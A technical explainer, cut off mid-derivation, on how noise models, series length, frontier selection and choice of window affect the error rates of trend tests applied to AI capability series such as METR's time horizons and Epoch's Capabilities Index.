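# Error rates of trend tests in AI capability forecasting: noise models, series length and the choice of window

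## Capability series and the questions a trend test asks

A trend test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a quantity rises or falls over time, or whether its pace has changed. In AI forecasting, the quantity is usually a capability series, meaning the scores of successive AI models on one scale, ordered by release date. Forecasters fit a straight line to the series and extend it to estimate when models will reach some level of ability. They also look for bends in the series, since an upward bend might mean that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research.

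Capability series are short. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of one of the two best-known series, covers 14 models. Only 11 of them were frontier models, which scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. With so few points, whether a bend counts as evidence depends a good deal on what the forecaster assumes about noise (the deviations of individual scores from the trend).

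### Two series, one number per model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It exists because benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models, wear out. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, a benchmark cannot separate a good model from a better one, and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the time this takes at one to three years. The index gets round the problem by linking many benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation behind it:

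$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 2 and the model's capability is half a unit above the difficulty, it scores $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

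The zero point and unit of this scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set both using one easy benchmark, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index has more convenient units. On that index, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures something easier to picture. Its time horizon is the human working time of tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (Where it lacks reliable timings it uses expert estimates.) It then runs an AI agent six times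 on every task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 h$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human $h$ minutes. Setting $p$ to one half gives the 50% horizon, $h=2^{\alpha/\beta}$. A model with $\alpha=6$ and $\beta=1$ has a horizon of 64 minutes. The number describes the difficulty of tasks; how long the agent itself works does not enter into it.

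Forecasters almost always plot the horizon on a logarithmic scale. METR found that an exponential curve fits the record much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and an exponential is a straight line on this scale. With base 2, the slope of that line is the number of doublings per year, and its reciprocal is the doubling time. The errors are also multiplicative. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes with an interval from 170 to 729, which is lopsided in minutes but closer to symmetric in doublings, at 0.9 below and 1.2 above. The log scale also makes METR's series easier to compare with Epoch's, because Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the horizon well ($R^2$ of 0.85). Steady growth in the score therefore corresponds to steady doubling of the horizon.

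Whether a capability series shows acceleration can depend on its scale. If four successive models have horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the series accelerates in minutes, because each step is larger than the last, but not on a log scale, where each step is one doubling. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about speeding up or slowing down need a measure with equal intervals, like degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI capability has them.

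A trend test can only detect a change of pace on the scale the forecaster has chosen. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, which makes the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If they are right, models that improved at a steady pace would have moved quickly through that range and then seemed to slow down.

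Neither series uses release dates to estimate its scores, so any straight-line trend in the plot comes from the models rather than the estimation method.

### Fitting a line to ten releases

The basic model for either series is

$$\text{score}_i=a+b\,t_i+\text{noise}_i$$

with $t_i$ the release date of model $i$, $a$ the starting level and $b$ the pace of progress. For METR's series, "score" means the logarithm of the horizon. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor therefore shifts $a$ and leaves $b$ alone. That helps to explain why ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, could find individual horizons uncertain by a factor of 2.3 while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

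An invented series makes the arithmetic concrete. Ten frontier models come out exactly three months apart, with these scores on some index:

| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 101 | 105 | 106 | 107 | 110 | 111 | 118 | 124 | 126 |
| Step from previous | – | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The least-squares line is the one that makes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. With $y_i$ for the scores and bars for averages, its slope is

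$$\hat b=\frac{\sum(t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

which comes to 2.90 points per quarter. The standard error estimates how far this slope would scatter if history ran again with fresh noise:

$$\text{SE}(\hat b)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2}},\qquad s^2=\frac{\sum(\text{residual}_i)^2}{n-2}$$

The residuals are the distances from the line, and $n$ is the number of releases. Here $s$ is 2.48 points and the standard error is 0.27. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives the t statistic, 10.6. With ten releases and two fitted numbers, the t statistic would fall beyond 2.31 in either direction only 5% of the time if there were no trend, so the slope is "statistically significant" by a wide margin.

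That 5% depends on the standard error formula's assumption that the noise is independent, meaning that one departure from the trend gives no information about the others.

### Three null hypotheses

A test needs a null hypothesis, the default explanation of the data that the test may reject. People who argue about trends in AI can have any of three null hypotheses in mind, and a t statistic that strongly rejects one may be irrelevant to another.

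Under the null hypothesis of no trend, $b$ is zero. Hardly anyone believes this about AI, and the data don't support it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, which implies a t statistic of about ten. Forecasters therefore learn little from a test that finds a significant trend in capabilities.

Someone who claims an acceleration has to beat the null of a constant trend: one line fits the whole series and the scores scatter independently around it. The rival account has a trend break, a change in the slope or level of the trend at some date, called the break date. For a change of slope in quarter 5 of the invented series, the model becomes

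$$\text{score}_i=a+b\,t_i+c\,\max(0,\,t_i-5)+\text{noise}_i$$

and the null is $c=0$.

The remaining null, a random walk with drift, also has a constant average pace, but its shocks last. Each score equals the previous score plus an average step $b$ and a random shock, and nothing pulls the series back to a line. If a model scores three points above expectations, a random walk raises every later forecast by three points, whereas independent noise around a line leaves the forecast for the next model on the line. Lasting shocks are plausible in AI because developers keep a training method that works and build the next model on it.

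### The same ten points, significant and unremarkable

Suppose a forecaster suspected in advance that progress would speed up in quarter 5, perhaps because a new training method arrived then. Fitting the broken line by least squares gives a slope of 1.78 points per quarter before the break and 4.42 after it. The change of slope, $c$, is 2.64 with a standard error of 0.61, so the t statistic is 4.35. If the trend were constant and the noise independent, a value that extreme would occur about three times in a thousand, well below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

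If the null is instead a random walk with drift, the evidence is the nine steps in the bottom row of the table. The five steps up to quarter 5 average 2 points and the four after it average 4, but the steps range from 1 to 7, and the standard error of the difference between the averages is 1.48. The t statistic falls to 1.35, and under this null a value at least that extreme would occur about 22% of the time.

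Both calculations use the same scores. The scores scatter around the broken line by only about 1.4 points, and the regression treats each of the four late scores as new evidence that the line has turned upwards. If shocks last, two lucky steps in a row (the 7 and the 6) are enough to lift every later score, so the late scores largely reflect those same two steps. With lasting shocks of the size these steps suggest, the regression's estimate of $c$ would scatter by about 1.6 points per quarter across reruns of history, whereas the formula gave 0.61. Ten points contain very little information about which kind of noise produced them, so the forecaster has to judge that on other grounds.

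This is why a test's result should be reported with two error rates. The first, the false positive rate, is the probability that the test reports a trend or a change when there is none. The usual cut-off for the t statistic sets this rate at 5% if the noise behaves as the test assumes. If it does not, the true rate can be far higher. Ho and colleagues ran their own acceleration detector on simulated data with no acceleration, and its false positive rate averaged 38%.

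A test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size when there is one. Suppose the pace in the invented series doubles, from 2 to 4 points per quarter, with noise as large as the estimates above. If the noise is independent, the broken-line test detects the change roughly four times in five. If the shocks last, the comparison of steps detects it about one time in five, so a null result is weak evidence that the pace stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speed-up on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, but cautions that it had little power to detect one because it had only about a year of early data.

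Arguments over AI trends also often involve the slope ratio and the truncation window. The slope ratio is the slope after a break date divided by the slope before it. In the invented series, this ratio is 2.5 using the broken line and 2.0 using the average steps, so the size of the acceleration also depends on the method. The truncation window is the part of the series, between a start date and an end date, that the forecaster keeps for the test. Dropping the first four releases from the invented series raises the least-squares slope from 2.9 to 4.1 points per quarter.

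METR's estimated doubling time also shortens as the start date moves later, from 196 days over the full record to 131 days from 2023 on and 89 days from 2024 on. A later start may isolate a period of faster growth, or it may happen to begin at a low point. It also always leaves fewer observations. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six observations.

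### What hangs on the answer

Forecast dates depend on the doubling time. Five doublings would raise Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That would take 2.7 years at 196 days per doubling, or 1.2 years at 89 days.

The noise model affects the forecast dates even when forecasters agree on the average pace. Considering only the uncertainty in the slope, the straight line with independent noise gives a 95% range of 2.1 to 3.3 years for the invented index to gain another 30 points. The random walk with drift has almost the same average pace but gives a range of 1.6 to 6.8 years.

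People do base forecasts on these slopes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's series the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a top horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run doubling rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the recent pace reflected the true trend. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been much too conservative, though the interval for the Opus 4.6 measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

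Company safety policies now also depend on the slope ratio. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

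METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's pace with access to internal data, and Cotra interprets its findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 on an internal version of the ECI, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 around METR's overall estimate of a doubling. He adds that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in level at Claude Mythos with no change of slope, and that only the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic redacted most of METR's further evidence of acceleration. On the published range alone, the pace could be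 well below the threshold or well above it.

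## Where the noise in capability series comes from

A forecaster can judge whether noise is likely to fade or last from what causes it. It helps to split a model's score into parts:

$$\text{score}_i=a+b\,t_i+u_i+g_i+e_i$$

The term $u_i$ is a real departure from the trend, meaning that model $i$ is better or worse than expected for its release date. The other two terms are measurement errors. The error $g_i$ comes from tasks, benchmarks and fitting methods that many models share, while $e_i$ is specific to model $i$. Only $e_i$ behaves roughly as the usual standard error formula assumes.

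### Luck with tasks and runs

An AI agent that attempts a task twice may pass once and fail once, but agents are fairly consistent on any given task, which limits this source of noise. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated runs in METR's data were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always passes about a third, always fails another third and has mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of passing each mixed task, six runs on one task are only as informative as single runs on 1.4 different tasks.

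Most of the noise therefore comes from the choice of tasks. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling families, tasks and runs, and the resulting intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction. A few tasks can greatly change one model's estimated horizon. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks.

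Errors like this are close to independent from one model to the next, except that models from the same developer can share strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A suite heavy in coding would therefore favour the same developer release after release.

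### Errors that models share

Every model in METR's series faces largely the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easier for AI than their human times suggest, all the horizons come out too long. Comparisons between models suffer less. If each model's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of two models have correlation $r$, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{difference})=2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

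If $\sigma$ is half a doubling, each model's 95% interval is about a factor of two either way. The interval for the ratio of two horizons is a factor of 2.7 either way if the errors are independent, and 1.6 if their correlation $r$ is 0.8. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the correlation makes comparisons only "a bit" tighter, so $r$ may be modest.

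A shared error distorts the slope when it varies with capability. A model's horizon depends heavily on tasks near the edge of its ability, so two models with similar horizons share more of their error than two with very different ones. Neighbouring models in the series therefore tend to lie on the same side of the trend line. This resembles AR(1) noise, in which a fixed fraction $\rho$ of each departure from the line carries over to the next observation.

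METR's January 2026 change of task suite shows how large shared errors can be. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These are the models for which it lists both estimates:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
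| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

Estimated horizons fell for the early models and rose for the later ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Most of this change came from the new tasks. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but three models that it ran on both systems with the new suite got nearly the same horizons. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but this is only weak reassurance because the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap heavily. A plot of the old residuals would not have revealed the problem, because an error that grows steadily along the series changes the slope of the fitted line without changing the residuals.

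The human times are another common source of error. METR has timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the others. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, they could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, a point Kwa credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

METR's March 2026 note shows that horizon estimates also depend on the analysis, even when the tasks are fixed. METR had mistakenly included a penalty that flattened its fitted success curves, which tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would cut recent horizons by up to 35%. One adjustment for errors in the human times lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and hardly affects models before Opus 4.5, though METR could not rule out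 a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Oddly, if the data were changed so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would drop to 9 hours, because the fitted curve would no longer need to be shallow to account for failures on easy tasks.

Nearly all these corrections fall on the newest models, and a test for a change of slope is especially sensitive to the end of the series. In a series like the invented one, with ten quarterly releases and a break in quarter 5, lowering the last score by one point lowers the overall slope by 0.055 points per quarter and the estimated change of slope by 0.21. The adjustment for human times lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 0.65 doublings. If Opus 4.6 were the last of ten such releases, this adjustment would lower the estimated change of slope by 0.55 doublings a year, more than a quarter of METR's long-run pace of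 1.9.

Epoch's index has a different route to shared error. Solving its equation for capability gives

$$C_m=D_b+\frac{1}{\alpha_b}\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$. If the fit makes a benchmark 0.1 units too difficult, it also makes a model 0.1 units too capable, unless results on other benchmarks pull the estimate back. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit does overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well, so errors of this kind would fall mainly on the latest models. When they refitted the index to 100 random selections of benchmarks, the frontier's estimated pace ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year (the central 95%). That is about as wide as the confidence interval from the regression itself.

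### Progress that carries over

The real departures, $u_i$, can persist from one model to the next, unlike bad luck with tasks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest case. A line fitted to Epoch's data in September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the following year, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. If the first of them had just been lucky, its successors should have fallen back to the old line.

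Extra computing power has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues model capability as $C=k\log F+b$, where $F$ is the computation used in training and $b$ reflects the quality of the algorithms. The value of $k$ averages 0.168 across three families of Llama models, so doubling the computation adds about 0.12 units, or two and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. A developer keeps that gain for as long as it trains at the larger scale, which makes it the kind of shock that a random walk describes.

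A forecaster has to separate a one-off gain from a change in the rate of gains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth rate of the time horizon as proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. On this model, a sudden purchase of chips would shift the level of the series, whereas a lasting change in compute growth would be a true trend break. Reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) may fall between the two. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the fast growth since 2024 will slow again once this training takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If so, the series would be steeper for a few years and then return to roughly its old slope.

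A real departure from the trend can be temporary. If a laboratory finds a method a year before its rivals would have, its model starts above the trend, but that lead shrinks as the rest of the field reaches the level it was already heading for. AR(1) noise with a high $\rho$ describes this better than a random walk does. Which of the two is right depends on whether something outside the models, such as steady growth in investment, keeps returning the field to the same trend line, and nobody has established that this happens.

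### Keeping only the record-setters

Forecasters often discard every model that failed to beat its predecessors. The remaining scores are the successive values of a running maximum, and a model is more likely to enter the series if its measurement error is positive. Five invented releases, one per quarter, show the effect:

| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 |
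| Measurement error | 0 | +3 | −6 | +3 | 0 |
| Measured score | 100 | 105 | 98 | 109 | 108 |
| Frontier model? | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The five errors average zero, and a line through all five scores has the correct slope of 2 points per quarter. But the three frontier models have an average error of +2, and the line through them rises by 2.86 points per quarter. The frontier series also excludes the quarter 4 model, which is the best of the five.

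How much this matters depends on the size of the noise relative to the true step between models. For two models whose true capabilities differ by $d$, with independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error of the later model when it sets a record is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt2}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The bias is $0.56\sigma$ if the models are equally capable, $0.29\sigma$ if $d=\sigma$ and only $0.03\sigma$ if $d=3\sigma$. Errors that all models share equally drop out of the comparison, so $\sigma$ here covers only the part that differs between them.

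A constant bias would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But the first model in a series is automatically a record, so selection doesn't bias its score, and this steepens the early part of the trend. A growing number of competitors can steepen the late part. The higher-scoring of two equally capable models has an average error of $0.56\sigma$, and the highest-scoring of ten has an average error of $1.54\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is half a doubling, going from two competitors to ten raises the record by about half a doubling without any progress in capability.

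Some of the selection in METR's series happens before measurement, which leaves gaps. After an update in May 2026, its list still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Choosing models by reputation doesn't favour lucky scores in the same way, since METR hasn't yet seen the scores. Among the models METR has measured, noise can still determine which ones count as frontier. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the previous best or 10% above it.

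### Irregular releases

AR(1) noise usually assumes equal gaps between observations. AI developers don't release models on a schedule, so the forecaster has to decide whether departures fade per release or per month. If they fade with calendar time, the correlation between two releases separated by a gap $\Delta$ is

$$\rho(\Delta)=e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets how long a departure lasts. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 over three months. It is then 0.13 over a year. The two versions of GPT-4 in the table above came out about eight months apart, which gives 0.26, while o3 and Claude Opus 4 were about five weeks apart, which gives 0.82. A single value of $\rho$ fitted to the whole series would overstate the first and understate the second. It would also seem to rise as releases became more frequent, even if the underlying process stayed the same.

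A random-walk model also requires an assumption about when shocks occur. If research adds shocks continuously, the variance of a step grows in proportion to the time between data points, so a large jump after a long gap is unremarkable. If each training run adds its own shock, the variance does not depend on the gap. Both assumptions are plausible, and the choice between them affects which steps in a series look surprising.

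### What the residuals show

Ho and colleagues examined the residuals in Epoch's data to justify the normally distributed noise in their simulations. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and a normal one, did not reject normality (p ≈ 0.81), but the Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling and Jarque–Bera tests did. This disagreement is unsurprising because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is comparatively insensitive to unusual values in the tails. Ho and colleagues call the normal assumption a limitation.

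None of these four tests checks whether the residuals are independent. The tests all ignore their order, so shuffling them among the release dates would not change the results. Strongly autocorrelated noise can still be normally distributed.

A close fit to a line doesn't rule out a random walk with drift either. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR reported an $R^2$ of 0.98 for a linear fit to the logarithm of the time horizon across 15 frontier models. A random walk with drift has an expected $R^2$ of about 0.99 if the 15 releases are equally spaced and the shocks are half the size of the average step.

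The missing number is the autocorrelation of the residuals, meaning the correlation between each departure and the next. Searches for a published estimate in either series found none, though they were not exhaustive. Anyone with the scores could compute one, but it would be imprecise. Consider a series with a constant average pace and evenly spaced releases, in which lasting shocks have variance $\sigma_u^2$ and independent measurement errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$. Successive steps then have correlation

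$$-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_u^2+2\sigma_e^2}$$

The correlation between successive steps is zero for a pure random walk and −0.5 for pure measurement error around a line, because a lucky score makes one step too large and the next too small. With nine steps, the estimated correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.24 to 0.33, so the two extremes are only about two standard errors apart. Most real series probably lie between them.

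### How much of a bend belongs to the scale

The objection that capability has no natural unit is especially serious for bends in a trend. Epoch's equation uses a logistic curve to set the intervals, so going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. Stretching the top of the capability scale and changing the curve to compensate would leave the predicted benchmark scores exactly the same, but a straight trend would then bend upwards. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the first of those gains about three times the second. The two versions fitted about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.864 and 0.868), so the data give little reason to prefer either set of intervals.

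New benchmarks can also create a bend in the trend. Suppose a recent benchmark separates models sharply, with a true slope $\alpha_b$ of 2, but the fit uses 1.5. The differences it measures between models then come out a third too large, and steady progress seems to speed up as such benchmarks replace older ones. The fit penalizes large parameter values, which could cause it to underestimate the slope in this way. One proposed explanation of the apparent acceleration in 2024 is that Epoch and METR both began to rely on more discriminating tasks just as reasoning models arrived. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

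Time horizons also depend on the slope of the success curve, $\beta$. In METR's formula, raising $\alpha$ by 0.5 adds half a doubling to the horizon if $\beta$ is 1, but two doublings if $\beta$ is 0.25. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that an almost flat success curve could yield an extremely short doubling time with virtually no additional automation. They prefer to measure the pace of progress by the change in success rates.

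Some of these objections have good answers. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly from its passes and failures, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty. After they rescaled these abilities to match METR's units, the two series were almost identical ($R^2$ of 0.996). METR's trend therefore doesn't come only from its assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. This is only a partial answer, because their ability scale also depends on a logistic curve.

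Another reply is that a forecaster may not need natural units. If a company sets a threshold on a particular index, a test on that index is enough for the company's question, as long as nobody rescales the index partway through the series. The test cannot show that the pace of "capability" itself has doubled.

Even on a fixed scale, the data constrain curvature poorly. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of growth to METR's task results, and all four fitted about equally well. The forecast date for a one-month horizon is September 2028 with the straight line and November 2027 with an accelerating curve. Kwa replied that the curved versions would fit badly if Moss included models back to 2019. When Moss added them, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, though all of the smooth curves fitted a visible kink poorly.

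Errors in estimated task length affect the long-run slope less than the slope over a short window. Kwa notes that METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so misjudging the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two would change the doubling time by less than a tenth. If the same error fell entirely within the final year of the series, it would equal more than half of a normal year's progress.

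## False positive rates under independent, autocorrelated and random-walk noise

A slope test can reject any proposed pace of progress, not only zero. For example, a forecaster might test whether recent models still follow METR's long-run rate. The test divides the gap between the fitted and proposed slopes by the standard error, and rejects the proposed slope if the result is beyond the usual cut-off. A false positive is a rejection of the true pace, which happens exactly when the 95% confidence interval around the fitted slope misses the true slope. If a test has a false positive rate of 26%, its "95%" intervals therefore contain the true slope only 74% of the time.

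If the noise is independent, normal and equally large throughout, the false positive rate is 5% for a series of any length. Short series give a rougher estimate of the size of the noise, but the t distribution corrects for this with a higher cut-off (2.31 for ten releases, 1.98 for a hundred). The higher cut-off does not correct for noise that carries over from one release to the next.

### How carry-over inflates the error of the slope

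The error in the fitted slope is a weighted sum of the noise, in which the first and last releases have the largest weights:

$$\hat b-b=\frac{\sum(t_i-\bar t)\,\varepsilon_i}{S},\qquad S=\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the departure of release $i$ from the true line. To get the variance of the slope, square this sum and take the average. With independent noise, the products of different departures average zero, which leaves $\sigma^2/S$, the square of the usual standard error. With AR(1) noise, two departures $k$ releases apart have correlation $\rho^k$, so the products remain:

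$$\text{Var}(\hat b)=\frac{\sigma^2}{S}\Big[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}w_k\,\rho^k\Big],\qquad w_k=\frac{\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)(t_{i+k}-\bar t)}{S}$$

The bracket is the variance inflation factor. In a long series, releases a few places apart lie at nearly the same distance from the middle, so $w_k$ is close to 1 for every lag at which $\rho^k$ still matters. The sum $\rho+\rho^2+\rho^3+\dots$ equals $\rho/(1-\rho)$, and the factor becomes

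$$1+\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho}=\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

*Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors* (Canjels and Watson, 1994) gives the same limit in terms of the size of the new shocks rather than the total noise.

The residuals of a long series still give a good estimate of $\sigma$, so the only fault in the reported standard error is the missing factor. The t statistic therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$ where the test assumes 1, and the false positive rate is

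$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

For $\rho=0.5$, the true variance is 3 times the reported one, so the standard error should be 1.73 times as large. The cut-off of 1.96 then works like a cut-off of 1.13, which normal noise exceeds 26% of the time. For $\rho=0.8$, the standard error should be 3 times as large, and the false positive rate is 51%. Even $\rho=0.2$, which is too small to detect in a series of ten releases, more than doubles the nominal 5% rate, to 11%. More data doesn't lower these rates, because the variance factor depends on $\rho$ but not on $n$.

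Autocorrelation is an especially serious problem when the explanatory variable is time. If both variables in a regression are AR(1) series, with carry-over $\rho$ and $\rho^*$, the factor is $(1+\rho\rho^*)/(1-\rho\rho^*)$. Granger and Newbold's *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974) takes this formula from the statistician Maurice Kendall. When $\rho$ and $\rho^*$ are both 0.8, the factor is 4.6. Calendar time advances by the same amount at every step, which corresponds to $\rho^*=1$, so with $\rho$ still at 0.8 the factor for a trend is 9.

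More frequent releases can make the problem worse. Take again departures that fade with calendar time and have a correlation of 0.6 over three months. With quarterly releases, the reported standard error is too small by a factor of 2 and the false positive rate is 33%. If the same field releases a model every month, the correlation between neighbours rises to 0.84, the factor to 3.4 and the rate to 57%. The slope is hardly any better known than before, since the extra models mostly share the departures of the ones around them, but the formula counts each as a fresh observation. (Extra models do help to average out the measurement error specific to each one.)

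### What changes with only ten releases

The formula $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ overstates how much autocorrelation increases the slope's variance in a short series. At $\rho=0.8$, a departure from the trend lasts about as long as a ten-release series, so it tends to raise or lower all ten scores together. This changes the level of the fitted line more than its slope.

A second effect works in the opposite direction. A fitted line follows slow-moving noise, so the residuals come out smaller than the true departures and the forecaster underestimates $\sigma$. For ten equally spaced releases, the exact calculation gives:

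| | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance inflation factor of the slope | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| The same in a long series | 3 | 9 |
| Average $s^2$ as a share of the true $\sigma^2$ | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| True standard error ÷ reported one | 1.66 | 2.49 |
| False positive rate | 21% | 40% |

The two effects nearly cancel for $\rho=0.5$, so the ratio of standard errors is close to its long-series value of 1.73. For $\rho=0.8$ the ratio is still well short of 3, though it reaches 2.86 by twenty releases. The wider cut-off for short series also lowers the rates a little. For a forecaster with ten releases, 26% and 51% are therefore somewhat too high, but the actual rates are still four and eight times the test's nominal rate.

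The table also shows why a plot of the residuals can be falsely reassuring. At $\rho=0.8$, the scores lie much closer to the fitted line than to the true one, and the forecaster sees only the fitted line.

### Why a random walk makes long series worse

With AR(1) noise the false positive rate levels off as the series grows. With a random walk it climbs towards 100%.

Let each step have a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. Canjels and Watson show that the slope of a line fitted to $n$ observations then has a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{6/(5n)}$. The slope does become more accurate with time, but slowly, since it amounts to a weighted average of about $n$ shocks. Meanwhile the walk wanders further and further from any line, and the typical residual grows to about $\sigma\sqrt{n/15}$. Putting that into the usual formula, in which $S$ is about $n^3/12$, gives

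$$\text{reported SE}\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{15}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{12}{n^3}}=\frac{0.89\,\sigma}{n},\qquad \frac{\text{true SE}}{\text{reported SE}}\approx\sqrt{1.5\,n}$$

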